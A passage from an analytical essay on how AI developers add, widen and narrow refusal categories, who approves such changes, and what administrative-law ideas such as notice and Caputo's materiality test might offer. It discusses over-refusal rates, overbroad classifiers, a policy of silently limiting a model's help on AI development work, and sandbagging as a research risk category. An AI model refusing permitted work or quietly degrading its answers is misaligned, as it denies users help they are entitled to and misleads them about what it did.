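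Governments can also press companies to widen prohibited categories. Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, describes how the largest online platforms moved away from American free-speech norms and agreed with the European Commission to respond to reports of hate speech within 24 hours. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, she attributes the change to threatened legislation and says market forces played little part. After the terrorist attacks of late 2015, EU regulators warned the companies that they would face ruinous fines and possible criminal penalties unless they removed extremist and hateful content quickly. European lawmakers then pressed them to ban "fake news" as well, arguing that this would help combat extremism.

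Citron calls this widening "censorship creep". She attributes it partly to vague definitions, which let officials fit whatever they dislike into a term like "extremist", and partly to the building of systems that make removal routine. Her evidence is stronger on the pressure to widen categories than on the results, because a lawmaker can demand a ban on fake news without getting one. But the incentives favor broader rules. An official who demands one doesn't have to answer complaints from people whose posts disappear, and a company facing a fine for each prohibited post it misses has little reason to insist on a narrow definition.

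### Systems built for one purpose

Once a blocking system exists, its use can widen, as happened with Cleanfeed in Britain. BT, the country's largest internet provider, introduced the filter in 2004 to block web pages containing child abuse images, using a list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity. Few people objected to this purpose.

Seven years later, six film companies brought a test case to make BT block Newzbin, a site that helped people find pirated films, according to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011). They had already won a judgment against the site, but it had reappeared offshore under another name, so the BT case became known as Newzbin2. BT argued that a blocking order would require general monitoring of its customers and violate the right to free expression. The High Court rejected both arguments, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded, and granted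 the injunction in July 2011.

BT's existing filter, Cleanfeed, counted against it in court. According to a summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, the court reasoned that BT "had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems" and could not now deny it. In October 2011 the judge settled the terms of the order, which SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces. The order applied to customers whose connections already ran through Cleanfeed. Three years later the same judge ordered internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods, in a case brought by Cartier's owner.

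This is a fairly pure example of Volokh's first mechanism. The filter made the second use inexpensive and left BT unable to argue that blocking was impractical. But the legal power came from copyright legislation, and a judge heard BT's objections before the block went live. Newzbin2 is therefore good evidence that infrastructure makes expansion easier, but weak evidence that expansion escapes scrutiny. An AI company whose classifier accepts any written policy is in BT's position from the start, because it can hardly tell a government or rights holder that its system is unable to refuse something new.

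The technology industry's shared database of terrorist content widened with no court involved. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database in December 2016, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which they founded in 2017, later came to run it. It holds hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company recognize a copy of an image or video that another member has already identified. Each company decides for itself whether to remove the copy.

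At first the database covered material linked to organizations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. In March 2019 a gunman who belonged to no listed organization livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand. The members then expanded the criteria to include footage that attackers produce during such events. In 2021 the forum expanded them again to include attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications and links to terrorist material.

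Each of these steps had a good reason, and a list of organizations could never have covered a man acting alone. But the authority behind the criteria also changed. States had agreed on the sanctions list, while the forum wrote the later criteria itself after consulting experts. A mistake in the shared system can also do more harm, because several companies may remove an image that was wrongly added.

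### New harms, and categories that contract

The best reply to worries about creep is that many categories grow because the world has changed, as in the Christchurch case. Anthropic banned cryptanalysis after models became good at it, and an earlier ban would have had little to prevent. A longer policy is therefore not evidence of scope creep. A more useful test is whether the people who approved the original rule would have approved the addition had they known the new facts. People who supported blocking footage from listed terrorist groups would probably have accepted adding the Christchurch footage, but those who supported blocking child abuse images might well have refused to extend the filter to pirated films.

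A slippery slope argument also needs a mechanism by which one step leads to the next. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on the structure of such arguments, claims only that accepting one argument makes a later one more likely, but not inevitable. Volokh is similarly careful in his introduction to *Slippery Slope June*, where he objects both to people who think the phrase settles a debate and to those who dismiss every such argument as a fallacy.

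*Slippery Slope Arguments* includes an example that shows how hard such arguments are to assess. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said that a measure on cigarette machines involved no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. Her prediction was wrong, but the sequence alone doesn't show that the first measure led to the second, because attitudes to smoking were changing in much of the country.

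Too much fear of a slippery slope can also defeat rules that would be good by themselves. As Volokh notes in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, people who favor a first measure may oppose it because they expect a worse one to follow. A critic who expects the cryptanalysis ban to spread to number theory should be able to explain how. One plausible answer is that the classifier already blocks some permitted number theory, and the company could widen the written rule to match instead of fixing the classifier.

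Prohibited categories can also narrow, sometimes within months. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that an updated classifier for Fable 5 had cut the number of biology-related queries sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its testing. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model remained unusable for professional research in biology.

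The 85% figure appeared again on 1 September, when the company released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, and links the changes to customer complaints. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

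Both percentages measure how much the number of interventions fell, but not how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. If Fable 5 used to divert 1,000 biology queries and now diverts 150, the 150 could be mostly dangerous or mostly harmless. Researchers measure over-refusal directly by using requests known to be harmless, as in the earlier tests of guards on Russian requests and on images. These tests give true error rates for the test collections, but the rates may not reflect a company's real traffic. To show that its categories had become more precise, a developer would need to publish the error rate on a sample of live requests before and after the change.

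Protest can also reverse a restriction. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on some AI development work without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that people should know when a tool's effectiveness is being limited. The developer Simon Willison (2026), who disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies, soon added a note that Anthropic had reversed the policy after researchers protested.

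These pressures don't push every company the same way at the same time. On the day Anthropic advertised fewer interventions, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its forthcoming Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop users' work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* notes that both companies were trying to reassure investors and governments as they prepared to go public. Complaints are more likely to narrow a category when they come from customers a company fears losing or from researchers with a large audience. A few number theorists whose sessions are blocked have less influence, even if the block is a mistake.

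## Who approves new categories inside AI companies now?

Pressure from customers or officials changes a refusal category only when it reaches someone with the power to change it. AI companies publish a fair amount about who has that power for catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, but very little about who has it for the everyday rules behind most refusals.

### Who decides on the most severe risks

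Many developers have a safety framework, a policy that lists the severe risks they test for and the safeguards they require before releasing a dangerous model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. Two of the main safeguards are training a model to refuse and blocking requests with classifiers, so adding a risk to a framework can lead to new refusals, although companies also have their models refuse many requests that their frameworks don't cover.

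The table shows who can change the list at four developers. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's February 2025 framework.

| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who decides | The board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Decides |
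| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not stated; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | CEO or the CEO's designee | Can review and reverse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group or any of several executives | Not stated; the legal department runs the process | Receives material updates "for oversight" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Not stated | Not stated; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates | Not stated |
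| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before adoption | General oversight |

Anthropic has the clearest rule. Its board must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need the trust's agreement. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one exception. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve.

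The policy changes often despite board approval. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and issued four more versions by 8 July, three of which revised the definition of a dangerous capability. Anthropic called the April changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that one of them included some substantive changes. A board may look less closely at a revision described that way.

At OpenAI, the CEO has more control. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes recommendations, but the CEO or a designee can act without it. The CEO or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The main check on the CEO is the board, which can reverse a decision after it is made.

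The "Update and approval process" section of OpenAI's other framework lists who may propose an update, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, but not who approves it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

Google reveals the least about its approval process. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organization GovAI, criticizes the company for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google (2026) does say that its Launch Review forum approves model releases, but a forum that approves a whole model may never consider whether one category of refusals is too broad.

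### Who decides on everyday rules

None of these bodies would review forged reference letters, the subject of the invented clause in an earlier example, as a severe risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A clause on forged letters would belong in the usage policy or a classifier.

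In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its platform safety teams define the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and take enforcement action. Anthropic gave a similar account in August 2025, writing that its Safeguards team designs the Usage Policy. In these accounts, neither company says who signs off on a new category, or whether adding one needs more senior approval than rewording an existing one.

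OpenAI also has the same teams write and enforce the rules. Staff who handle abuse every day know where the rules fail, but they have little reason to think about ordinary users, such as an office assistant drafting letters for her boss.

The question of who approves changes also applies to behaviour documents. Anthropic names the main writers of its constitution, beginning with the philosopher Amanda Askell, but the people who write a document don't necessarily have the authority to adopt it. OpenAI relies on its Model Spec to restrict political manipulation, but the duties it lists for the Safety Advisory Group don't include approving changes to the Spec.

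The least documented decisions concern classifier settings. Anthropic's board-approved policy requires classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons to stay at least as robust as the first ones the company deployed for this purpose, but it sets no maximum. The policy would therefore restrict an employee who wanted to weaken such a classifier, but not one who wanted to widen it. This makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but it leaves the company's most formal approval process offering little protection against excessive refusal.

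OpenAI comes slightly closer to setting an upper limit. Its Safety Advisory Group "will strive" to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is an aim rather than a rule, and it covers only the severe risks in the framework.

An appendix on computer security in the same document offers a better template for approving changes to classifiers. For its more dangerous models, OpenAI requires a formal process in which staff authorize, document, test and approve changes to systems before deployment. Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver, and staff must be able to undo a change. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this process covers the text that a classifier reads as its policy. If it did, the program in the forged-references example could not have activated its own clause.

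Boards can't realistically approve each new refusal category. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had stopped relying on tests the board had approved in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Classifier rules can change daily. A board could still decide which kinds of change staff may make without its approval, and which kinds software may make without staff approval.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list

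OpenAI's revision of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 is the best-documented example of a company changing its list of risks. The company set five tests for a tracked category, which is a capability that it measures before major releases and prepares safeguards against. The risk from the capability must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the model to severe harm
- measurable, so that tests can show how close a model is to enabling the harm
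- severe, on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars
- new, in that people could not cause the same harm with the tools of 2021
- immediate or impossible to remedy

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria for the tracked list. OpenAI also created five research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. Two of these, sandbagging (performing differently on tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards, concern models that subvert attempts to control them. Two more came from splitting an older category on model autonomy. OpenAI moved the fifth, nuclear and radiological weapons, down from the tracked list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

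OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely, arguing that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

The change ended the framework's requirement to track persuasive ability and prepare safeguards in case a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI kept its rules against political manipulation and against using its tools for campaigning or lobbying, and it continued to investigate influence operations. The change also affected who could alter the rules next. The CEO had to decide on changes to the framework, and the board could reverse those decisions, whereas the approval process for the usage policy is largely unpublished.

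The revision documents the approved change quite well. It has a change log with twelve entries, and readers can apply the five tests themselves and disagree. One could argue, for instance, that a manipulated election is severe and very hard to remedy. But OpenAI didn't publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on the revision, so outsiders can't tell whether the group favored dropping persuasion or the CEO overruled it.

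Google did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause harm on a severe scale. The two companies presumably had access to much the same public research, so their disagreement suggests that choosing the list involves both measurement and judgment about which harms count and what a company can usefully do about them.

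Harmful manipulation then returned to one of OpenAI's own lists, most likely because a regulator asked for it. OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice also requires signatories to assess. The framework's threshold for severe harm is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

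OpenAI still bases its approach on the Preparedness Framework, but parts of it became outdated in 2026. The 2025 version said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the highest level of danger. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and promised to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation and linked to the 2025 revision.

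By then, OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet and required new monitoring whenever Astra used tools. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was also working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before such training continues. These measures mostly restrict research rather than users' requests, but they show that in an emergency staff may tighten safeguards before revising the general policy. An approval process therefore needs a way to review urgent changes after they take effect.

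### The legal right to choose

No general law in the United States requires a developer to ask anyone before refusing a new kind of request. The developer's power to do so comes first from its contract with users, who accept terms that include the usage policy and let the company revise it. Under OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, the company had to give 30 days' notice of changes that materially harmed users, other changes could take effect when posted, and users who disagreed had to stop using the service. Such terms give users access to a service but do not guarantee an answer to any particular question.

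The US Constitution may also protect a company's choice of refusal categories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive activity, much like a newspaper editor's work. A state may not interfere with that activity just because the state would prefer a different balance of views.

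This protection may not extend to an AI model's refusals. People write the posts in a feed, whereas a model generates its own answers. In May 2025, early in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool decide what is hateful. She asked whether a human being had then made an expressive choice to exclude those posts, but left the question open. A concurrence by one justice doesn't bind lower courts. Still, a company that lets software invent and enforce categories may weaken its claim that the categories express its judgment. Keeping a person in the approval process could therefore have legal value for the company, in addition to its value to users.

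### Why hold a company to an agency's standards?

Administrative law binds agencies because they exercise public power. An agency can fine people or close their businesses, and the people it regulates can't choose a different agency. A developer that declines to help with a cipher does none of this. It also has its own freedom to protect, and few people think a magazine should consult the public before it stops printing horoscopes. On this view, it is a mistake to ask who may legitimately authorize a refusal category, since the answer is simply the company.

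This is largely right about what US law requires. Scholars of platform governance accept much of it but deny that it settles how a company should behave.

In *The New Governors* (2018), Kate Klonick studied how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube developed their rules on speech. She found that the platforms had detailed rules, people trained to apply them and ways to revise them, much like a legal system, but little direct accountability to users. She argues that comparing platforms to a government or a newspaper misses how they work, and she doesn't conclude that courts should treat them as the state.

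Nicolas Suzor's *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018) goes further and proposes standards. Suzor assessed the terms of service of 14 large platforms against values associated with the rule of law, including consent, stable rules and fair enforcement, and found that they performed poorly. He thinks these values matter wherever one party governs another, even if neither is a government, and that contract law does little to secure them. A user who clicks "accept" on terms that the company can rewrite has consented only weakly.

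Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reviewing individual mistakes can't fix a system that makes millions of decisions, and that oversight should extend to earlier choices about design and staffing. One of her proposals is to separate the people who enforce content rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying. At an AI company, this would mean that the person who approves a new refusal category should not also be responsible for keeping a release on schedule or a government customer happy.

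These replies work better for some parts of administrative law than for others. Explaining a new rule and recording who approved it takes little work and doesn't limit the company's choices. A mandatory comment period could leave a dangerous capability available for weeks, and forcing a company to answer requests it wants to refuse might conflict with *Moody*.

Competition also complicates the argument from platforms to AI companies. Someone who leaves a social network loses contact with friends and followers, but someone who wants help with a proof can often paste it into another company's model within a minute. Customers who leave also put pressure on a developer, and complaints had already contributed to Anthropic's decision to reduce some of its interventions. Users with enough technical skill can download a model and run it themselves, and no developer can then change its policy.

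But switching to another company is less effective when competitors adopt the same rule. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography safeguards jointly, so a number theorist whose work Anthropic blocked could not assume that OpenAI would accept it.

Safety frameworks can also encourage companies to copy each other's restrictions. Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it reduces risk much better than Anthropic's own and costs about the same or less. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five tests. Copying is a sensible way to spread good safety measures, but it can also spread overly broad ones. Competition can also lead companies to loosen restrictions. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and the change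 doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Leaving also requires knowing that something has changed. A business that has built a product on one model may discover a new category only when its customers complain, and switching could then take weeks of testing. The private-company objection is therefore most persuasive for visible rules that competitors don't share, such as one developer's ban on erotica. It is much weaker for a silent change, or for a category that every leading developer adopts at about the same time.

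### When the government is behind a private rule

The objection also depends on companies choosing their own rules freely. If an official threatens a company until it adopts a refusal category, that category looks like any other clause in the usage policy, and the official avoids passing a law or defending one in court. European pressure on platforms, which Citron described as a cause of censorship creep, worked partly in this way, although much of it was public.

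The US Supreme Court addressed such threats in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The group alleged that she had also offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that her conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use the threat of punishment to make private companies suppress its speech.

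The rule is hard to use when outsiders cannot see what happened. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about subjects such as Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials, because they could not show that officials had caused particular restrictions and were likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials. Having ruled on standing, the Court did not decide whether the officials had gone beyond persuasion to coercion.

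Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, wrote to a congressional committee that senior officials had repeatedly pressed his staff for months in 2021 to censor some content about Covid-19. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions had been the company's own. Both claims may be true, which is why it can be so difficult to trace a rule to its source, and the people whose posts were removed in 2021 had no such letter to rely on.

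AI companies openly consult governments about risk. OpenAI considers feedback from the US government and its partners when deciding which capabilities to track. It also plans to strengthen safeguards against nuclear and radiological risks in consultation with US officials, who can see classified information that its own staff may not. Such advice can make a category more accurate. But OpenAI describes these consultations only in general terms, so readers can't tell which later restrictions, if any, came from them.

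The cryptanalysis ban shows why a company should identify the source of a rule. In the joint statement that preceded it, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They had consulted closely with officials, but they presented the new safeguards as their own and mentioned no government order. The weaknesses their models had found also gave both companies an obvious reason of their own to act. The ban should therefore be treated as Anthropic's decision.

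If an official suggested a particular restriction, a researcher blocked by it would face the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. She would have to separate the official's suggestion from the company's own motives, using emails she has never seen. A company could spare her much of this work by recording, for each new category, whether a government requested it and under what legal authority. Some details might have to stay secret, but she would at least know whether to complain to the company or to her representative in Congress.

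## When does an updated model amount to a new rule that needs notice?

A record of who requested a category helps only people who know that something has changed, and a model update can change the answers without changing the written policy. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes a test for when such an update amounts to a new rule, based on the law governing when US agencies must notify the public of a change.

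### What notice and comment is for

Federal agencies can make rules that bind the public much as a statute does. Before issuing one, an agency normally has to follow section 553 of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, which requires it to:

- publish the proposed rule, or a description of the issues, and cite its legal authority
- accept written comments from the public and consider them
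- explain the basis and purpose of the final rule
- publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect

The agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal the rule. It can skip the 30-day wait if the new rule lifts a restriction, so it can loosen a rule faster than tighten one. Anyone with an interest in a rule can also petition the agency to change or repeal it. A number theorist whose work Anthropic blocks can use a feedback command but has no similar right to petition.

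The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) collects the reasons courts have given for notice and comment. The procedure gives people fair warning and a chance to be heard, and it gives the agency a chance to catch its own mistakes. Some judges add that it partly makes up for unelected officials writing the rules.

The argument about mistakes applies most easily to refusals. One comment from an office assistant who drafts letters for her boss would have exposed the flaw in the invented clause on forged references.

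### The exemption for interpretations

The act exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency tells the public how it reads an existing law or regulation. These rules don't have the force of law, but a new reading can still matter a great deal to the people it affects. In 2006 the Department of Labor advised that mortgage-loan officers were exempt from overtime pay. In 2010 it withdrew the advice and concluded that they weren't, although the regulation had not changed and the department took no public comments.

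The Mortgage Bankers Association sued, relying on a doctrine from the federal appeals court in Washington. Under that doctrine, an agency that significantly revised a settled interpretation had in effect amended the regulation, so it had to take comments first. The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that since an agency doesn't need comments to issue an interpretation, it doesn't need them to replace one, and that courts may not add procedures that Congress left out. She also thought the doctrine misused the word "amend", which means changing a text, not interpreting it.

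Agencies still have to justify a new interpretation, and they must explain it more fully if people have relied seriously on the old one. But *Perez* makes the label on a change very important. Anthropic called its new section on deceptive campaigns a consolidation of existing rules. An agency that could defend that description in court would not have needed to take comments.

### The exemption for good cause

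An agency can also skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish its reasons with the rule. Seidenfeld writes in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2024) that the impracticability and public-interest grounds traditionally covered only unforeseen emergencies and cases where advance notice would undermine the rule.

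Agencies use the exemption often. The Congressional Research Service cites a Government Accountability Office study of rules issued from 2003 to 2010. Agencies published 35% of major rules, those with large economic effects, without first proposing them. They claimed good cause for 77% of these, or about 27% of all major rules. They also claimed it for about 27% of smaller rules.

Courts say they read the exemption narrowly. They expect an agency that claims a threat to public safety to document it, and they sometimes strike down a rule when the agency's reasons are weak. But an administration can also use the exemption to advance its wider agenda. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use it when repealing regulations they considered unlawful.

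Agencies that claim good cause often issue an interim final rule. It takes effect on publication, but the agency invites comments and usually promises a revised version. This seems a sensible compromise, although agencies often don't issue the revision. According to a 2020 analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank, agencies issued no replacement for 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% in Trump's first term.

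### Changes that people could not have foreseen

Publishing a proposed rule does little good if the agency then adopts a different one, so courts ask whether the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that affected people could have anticipated it. If they could not have, the agency must give them another chance to comment.

A recent example concerns stabilizing braces, which attach a pistol to the shooter's forearm. In 2012 the federal firearms bureau told a business that its brace did not turn a pistol into a short-barreled rifle, which the law restricts much more heavily. In 2021, after many people had begun firing braced pistols from the shoulder, the bureau proposed a points system for distinguishing pistols from short-barreled rifles. Its final rule dropped the points and listed six factors to weigh together, including how commonly YouTubers demonstrated a weapon's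 likely use.

In *Mock v. Garland*, Judge Jerry Smith (2023) wrote for a federal appeals court that the challengers would probably win. As the Northern District of Texas later recounted, the appeals court found it "relatively straightforward" that the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal. According to Midpage's *Mock v. Garland*, the court also rejected the government's argument that the rule was merely interpretive, because the rule had the force of law. Gun owners could not have commented on the final rule's balancing test because they had never seen it, though they could have added up the points for their own pistols under the proposal and told the bureau if the result was absurd.

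The Constitution separately requires fair notice before the government punishes someone. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) concerned a ban on indecent broadcasts. In 2001 the commission had issued guidance suggesting that a brief swear word would usually not be indecent. Fox then broadcast two live awards shows in which celebrities swore, and ABC showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in a police drama. In a 2004 decision about a different program, the commission said that even a single swear word could be indecent. It applied this stricter approach to the earlier broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations a total of about $1.24 million.

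The Supreme Court ruled against the commission because neither network had fair notice. It explained that people need to know what a rule requires so they can follow it, and that rules must be precise so officials don't enforce them arbitrarily. The commission did not fine Fox, but the Court ruled for Fox too, partly because the commission could have counted the finding against Fox in a later case. The commission remained free to adopt a stricter policy for the future.

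This principle applies more naturally to penalties than to refusals. A model that declines a chemistry question today does not punish anyone who asked it yesterday. But if a company runs a new classifier over old conversations and suspends a student for what the classifier flags, the company treats her much as the commission treated ABC. A company could tighten a filter immediately and still avoid this by promising not to penalize requests that its rules allowed at the time.

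### Caputo's test for model updates

Caputo starts from the government's own use of AI. In their 2025 inventory, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If an agency retrained a model that assesses disability claims, more applicants could lose even though the regulation stayed the same. An agency that had to take comments on every minor adjustment could hardly update its model at all, but one that never had to take comments could change the rule without telling anyone.

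He proposes requiring action only when a change is material, and he gives four factors for judging this. He writes about government agencies, so the last column of the table extends his proposal by applying the factors to a company's refusals.

| What changes | Caputo's question for an agency | Possible equivalent for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Does the rate of approvals or denials shift substantially? | The model refuses 6% of permitted requests instead of 3% |
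| Reasoning | Do different factors now drive the results, such as medical evidence instead of work history? | The model used to refuse because of a user's stated plans and now refuses at the name of a chemical |
| Affected groups | Does the update treat some groups differently or serve them worse? | Refusals rise sharply for nurses but not for other users |
| Architecture | Has the basic structure of the system changed? | A classifier that reads a written policy replaces one with fixed categories |

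Caputo wants the agency to set a numerical threshold in advance for changes in outcomes. A change in reasoning can be material even if the totals stay the same, because people may need to present their cases differently. He suggests running the old and new versions on the same cases and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to see whether its reasoning has shifted. These tools still give only limited insight into large models, so reasoning is probably the hardest factor to apply.

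After a material change, the agency would have to notify the public and explain the expected effects, and larger changes would require more. Caputo compares this duty to the logical outgrowth test. In both cases, the people affected face a rule that differs from the one they were told about.

The agency would also update what he calls a Model and System Dossier, a file on the design, testing and use of each AI system it relies on. Its change log records any retraining or fine-tuning, any change to the data or to the processing before and after the model runs, and the reasons for each. Every update goes into the log, but only a material one requires notice. The dossier also records who may authorize changes, how well the system works for different groups and types of case, and what results would prompt a review.

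An AI company could keep the same log for its classifiers. The entry for the lower cut-off that blocked the landlord's rent reminder would give the date, the old and new numbers, the reason and who approved the change, and would take a few minutes to write. Without it, an employee handling the landlord's complaint might look for a fault in the model and find none.

The dossier would also affect how courts review an agency's decisions. If the agency had tested and monitored its system properly and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Caputo acknowledges that the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then just add paperwork.

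### Does the proposal survive *Perez*?

A retrained model looks a lot like a new interpretation of an unchanged regulation, which needs no comment period under *Perez*. Caputo replies that his test depends on the substance of a change, and argues that an update that materially alters the standard an agency applies has amended the rule in practice, so the ordinary amendment procedure should apply.

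This is close to the mortgage bankers' losing argument that the agency had in effect amended its regulation. Caputo may have a stronger case when a model actually decides claims, because the Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that interpretive rules do not bind anyone. The Court also declined to consider whether the 2010 interpretation was really a binding rule, since the bankers had not argued this in the lower courts. The challengers in the stabilizing-brace case succeeded with that kind of argument. Even so, the safest way to adopt the proposal would be for Congress to enact it, as *Perez* expressly allows.

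The reply also raises the question of how much procedure a material change requires. Caputo describes the duty as lighter than full notice and comment, but full notice and comment is the ordinary way to amend a binding rule. He may intend full notice and comment for the largest changes and simple notice for the rest, since he wants the requirements to grow with the significance of the change.

A company doesn't face this difficulty, because *Perez* limits what courts may impose on agencies. Even agencies may offer more procedure than the act requires. An AI developer could adopt the four factors as its own policy.

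### A small change overall and a large one for chemistry students

Suppose a developer tests every update on the same 8,500 permitted requests, 100 of which are questions that chemistry students typically ask. The latest update gives these invented results:

| Requests | Number | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry students' questions | 100 | 5 (5%) | 22 (22%) |
| All other requests | 8,400 | 250 (3.0%) | 250 (3.0%) |
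| Total | 8,500 | 255 (3.0%) | 272 (3.2%) |

If the developer gives notice only when the overall rate rises by at least half a percentage point, it would not give notice of this update. The rate has risen by only 0.2 points, although the model now refuses more than four times as many of the students' questions. Because the students' questions make up only about 1% of the test, the model could refuse 47 of the 100 before the overall rate reached the threshold. If the same update had also led the model to answer 17 poems it used to refuse, the overall rate would not have changed.

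The change exceeds a second threshold, which requires notice when refusals rise by at least 5 points for any one group. The students' rate has risen by 17 points.

An update that crosses the threshold needs an authorizer, who can keep it, fix it or cancel it, though the update isn't necessarily bad. This applies whether the new model learned to refuse questions about explosives and now also refuses questions with similar vocabulary, or staff decided that some coursework is too close to weapons chemistry. The test works even if nobody wrote a clause or meant to change anything, so it is especially useful for refusals that arise from training.

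### Who chooses the questions?

A group threshold protects only the groups that the developer thought to include. If the developer had put the chemistry students into a group of 1,000 science students, the same 17 extra refusals would have raised that group's refusal rate by only 1.7 points. If the test had included no chemistry questions, it would have missed the extra refusals. A general test set would probably also contain very few questions about number theory.

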